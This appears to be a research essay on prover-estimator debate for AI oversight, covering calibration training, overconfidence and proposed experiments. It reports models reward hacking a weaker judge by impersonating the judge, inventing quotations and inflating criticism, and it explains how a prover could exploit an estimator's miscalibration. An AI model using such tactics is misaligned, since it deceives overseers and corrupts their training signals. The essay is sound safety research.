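Some results are hard to interpret because Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims were true. If 60% were true, an estimator that labeled every subclaim true would also have had an accuracy of 0.6. They describe two comparison methods, a single model that answers directly and a debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but give results for neither. They also don't report how often the debates ended in the right answer.

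The swings in the Brier penalty may be mostly chance. An estimator that gives 70% to claims that are true 70% of the time gets a penalty of 0.09 for each true claim and 0.49 for each false one. Its average is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an estimator that always says 50%. This difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent scores. Guan and Hou averaged the untrained models' penalties over only three debates at a time.

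They also kept the trees shallow and planted no obfuscated arguments, as they acknowledge. The models failed to learn the ordinary game, so the experiment never tested whether the protocol defends against obfuscated arguments.

Guan and Hou call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", yet the first limitation they list as a likely cause is model size and available computing power. The larger runs are weak evidence against that explanation, but eight billion parameters is still small, and those runs shared the design's other weaknesses. We can't tell from the experiment whether the prover failed because gradient training can't find the equilibrium or because it received 20 weak updates based on incoherent subclaims.

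### Training a model to know how sure it is

Training with a proper score can work well when a model gives one answer and one confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence.

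They measured calibration error and AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidences don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| | Reward for correctness only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
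| AUROC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The calibration error was close to zero on familiar questions but still 21 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. A prover that noticed this overconfidence could profit by repeatedly betting "too high". The model's confidences in rival answers to the same question also added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar subjects, although only one could be right.

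Damani and colleagues also show that the log score doesn't work in this reward. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives no penalty, for a total reward of 0. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer with honest confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 minus a log penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The deliberate mistake gets the higher expected reward until the model is about 65% sure of its best answer. With the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being right gets p² on average, so a more probable answer always has a higher expected reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit badly designed rewards of this kind, and lose accuracy mainly on harder questions. Prover-estimator debate avoids this particular problem because the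 estimator doesn't choose the claims it scores.

Separating the two jobs may also improve predictions of which answers are right. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of their model only to make these predictions. On mathematics, it reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the model that did both jobs. On other subjects, it did worse than the combined model, at 0.55 compared with 0.60.

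### Why confidence gets stuck

A model can become better calibrated without getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason at length. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't rise. After this training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

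They trace this to how the model stated confidence before training. Fewer than 5% of its stated confidences were below 50%, even though many of its answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, and in the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analyze, the push toward each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model can say either 95% or 50%, and says 95% in 99 of 100 answers, the push toward 50% is about 25 times weaker than if it said both equally often.

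To address this, they first taught the model to state a wider range of confidences. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solved a question 60% of the time, a right response got a target of 80% and a wrong one got 30%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of responses for each target value before starting reinforcement learning. This improved calibration and AUROC under five training methods. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that stated a confidence before reasoning. Their estimates collapsed to a handful of values unless training began with those estimates alone.

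Guan and Hou's estimator wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, so this problem doesn't explain its failure. But a faithful version of the protocol would probably run into it. The estimator's reward depends on which subclaims the prover chooses and which way the prover bets, so trainers would have to use reinforcement learning or something close to it.

Judging obfuscated arguments also requires unusually fine distinctions between probabilities. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models on a version of the Brier score and proves that the best strategy is to state the available value closest to the true probability. A model that can state only whole percentages would therefore round 99.9% up to 100%. An estimator that did this for each of a thousand intervals that might contain a factor of a composite number would accept that the number is prime.

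### Probabilities for each step

An estimator has to judge many subclaims, and training a model to do this is harder than training it to state one confidence per answer. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had Llama 3.1 8B break its long factual answers into separate claims and state a confidence for each. They checked the claims against evidence from web searches. When they rewarded correct claims and low Brier penalties together, about 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 90%, whether or not the claims were true. AUROC rose only from 0.605 to 0.620. Rewarding calibration alone did no better, with an AUROC of 0.602.

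Liu and Wang argue that reinforcement learning compared answers that made different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected which claims the model had made rather than how well it had judged them. They got better results from pairs of answers with identical claims, one of which had corrected confidences. Training the model to prefer the corrected version raised AUROC to 0.648, and a final stage of training for accuracy raised it to 0.667.

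This difficulty should be smaller in prover-estimator debate. The prover fixes the subclaims, so trainers can sample several sets of probabilities for the same subclaims and compare them. *LoVeC* (2025) includes a task with this structure, in which the text is fixed and the model only adds a confidence to each sentence. But an AUROC of 0.667 means the model ranks a true claim above a false one only two times in three, so a prover with better knowledge could find many profitable bets.

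*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a weaker goal than matching confidence to correctness, which it describes as brittle when a model is also learning to reason. The method instead rewards the model for giving higher confidence to more promising partial solutions. That would not be enough for an estimator, because if it ranked every subclaim perfectly but stated each probability ten points too high, a prover could win by always betting "too high".

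Long chains of reasoning may add to the difficulty. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) computed a model's confidence from its word probabilities and found that the calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. These figures compare confidence with whether the final answer was right, so they don't show how well a model can judge a single step.

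### Overconfidence during a debate

Arguing a side seems to make models more overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models and had each debater privately state its chance of winning after each of three speeches. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%, but the average stated chance started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up at least 75% sure that they would win.

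The models' average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when they debated identical copies of themselves, so expecting a weak opponent doesn't fully explain their confidence. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50% and rose to 57.1%.

These results come from older models and concern the chance of winning, which an estimator never has to state. An estimator also doesn't defend an answer, which may reduce this bias. But models that discuss a problem cooperatively can be just as overconfident. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small model Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1% during debates about hard arithmetic problems and was right 14.4% of the time. Depending on the model, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidences stated in that experiment were exactly 100.

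Confidence can also persist regardless of the evidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models' confidence in the second round of a discussion correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first round, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. An estimator like this would look consistent from round to round and then lose at the leaf. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidences that cooperating models state, but on a scale from 0 to 10, which is too coarse for obfuscated arguments.

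### Are the probabilities consistent?

The best current models come close to coherence without any special training. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models' direct estimates agree with the estimates implied by their answers to related questions. Suppose a model gives a source a 60% chance of being careful, and gives the source's report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. The model should then give the report a 74% chance of being true overall. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

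GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the implied ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models did much worse when a claim was true only if all of its subclaims were, and the evidence was described in words, without numbers. In these cases, the average gap was equivalent, for a probability near 50%, to about 15 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. The same two models were off by only two or three points on simpler verbal problems. Claims that depend on all of their subclaims are also the ones that make obfuscation easy.

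Potash's most useful distinction for debate is between random and persistent inconsistency, because a prover can exploit only the persistent kind. He asked some of the questions in three wordings to see whether the gap between direct and implied answers changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, while more of Gemini's persisted. On the verbal claims with several subclaims, Gemini's direct answers were lower than the implied ones by the equivalent of about eight points near 50%. A prover facing such an estimator could bet "too low" every time.

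A debate estimator would have one advantage over Potash's models, because it has access to the probability it stated a round earlier and can choose a joint distribution that matches. This makes coherence much easier, but if that probability was wrong, matching it only passes the error on to the subclaims.

Potash also found that larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern when they compared models' stock forecasts, where the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Trainers could therefore use incoherence to decide which debates to examine, even when nobody knows the right answers.

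Other tests show that coherence depends on the kind of question. In *OptimismBench* (2026), recent models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone on only 0% to 10% of the English items. But when a probability should have moved steadily in one direction as a condition grew stronger, it moved the other way in about 30% of cases. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to output probabilities directly. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064, compared with 0.122 for the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated in words.

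### Debates that reward the judge's verdict

Reinforcement learning can work in a debate when the rules are simpler. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to play both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the share against her. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

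Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

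The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, when nobody knows the right answers, trainers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit on his criticism, he wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed in these trials. The team had to limit Bob to 150 words, which may also have kept him from explaining subtle mistakes. Even then he used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations. Letting Alice reply to Bob recovered most of the lost accuracy, although she too began using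 capitals and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent project that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems. There, too, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge got worse during training. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems at the start, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the project handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments.

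Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, provided that Alice's answers improve, because they would deploy only Alice's first answer. In prover-estimator debate, the second player's behavior matters more, because an estimator that states bad probabilities gives the prover a way to get rewarded for a false answer.

Neither project tested the defense against obfuscated arguments. The debaters stated no probabilities for subclaims, and the judge read Alice's whole solution instead of following one path through a tree too large to read. Nobody planted mistakes that Bob couldn't find. But the results do show that reinforcement learning can train models for a two-player debate, if the models are capable and the training is done with some care. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. The results make it less likely that Guan and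 Hou's prover failed to improve because of some general obstacle to training debaters.

The results may not carry over to human judges either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters weren't trained to debate, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with tactics like Bob's.

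### A test of the defense itself

A direct test needs arguments whose flaws the experimenters know and the debaters can't find. The factoring example would provide them easily. The experimenters multiply two secret primes to get N and tell both debaters that N is composite. The prover can either say that N is composite and cite the primality test, or say that N is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and argue that each interval contains no factor. If the prover splits the range into ten intervals and each of those into ten more, exactly one of the 100 leaves is false. The experimenters know the factors, so they can decide any leaf instantly and without error.

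The numbers only have to be too hard for the debaters. The experimenters would forbid code, limit reasoning time, and check that neither model can name the false leaf more than about one time in 100. They would also supply the basic splits into intervals, so an incoherent breakdown like the one in Guan and Hou's transcript couldn't ruin the test.

The theory predicts that in this game, with ρ = 2 and two rounds, a lying prover will earn an average reward of zero against a good estimator, and an honest one will earn at least 0.125. If training works, the prover should learn to say "composite". Detecting a lie that earned a tenth of the honest reward would take about 250 debates, and detecting one that earned a hundredth would take about 25,000.

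Three variations would test the known weaknesses.

- **N is prime, and the prover may argue only from intervals.** Every leaf is true, but the argument needs all 100. An estimator should find that denying the conclusion costs it only 0.01 at the leaf, so the prover should lose most of its reward for a true answer.
- **The prover knows the factors.** Lying and then betting against the false leaf should pay well if the estimator can't see the prover's working, and stop paying if it can.
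- **The claim rests on a majority of separate facts.** The argument is now stable, so an honest prover should earn its full reward even against an estimator trained to deny everything.

The experimenters should run each version with the protocol's zero-sum reward and again with Guan and Hou's Brier penalty, using the same models and number of debates. If only the Brier version fails, the change of reward caused the failure. They should also freeze the trained estimator and train a new prover against it. The original prover may have received a low reward only because it never found the estimator's weaknesses. A new prover would expose them if it started getting more reward by lying.

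The order of training matters too. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure the leaf verdicts are reliable, then training the estimator alone on a fixed set of subclaims until its Brier score improves, and only then letting the two sides adapt to each other. The work on confidence suggests adding a stage that teaches the estimator to use the full range of probabilities, including values as precise as 99.9%. If training still failed after the models had learned each skill separately, Guan and Hou would have a much stronger case that the problem is structural.

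The method could work on factoring and still fail on questions like those about icebergs and water pipes, where people have to judge the leaves and the prover has to find its own subclaims. For a second test, experimenters could insert errors into long technical reports, some easy to locate and some that only show up as a contradiction between distant sections. Human experts would judge the leaves, and the experimenters would measure how often the experts were wrong. The most important comparison would be between reports with a hidden error and equally long reports without one.
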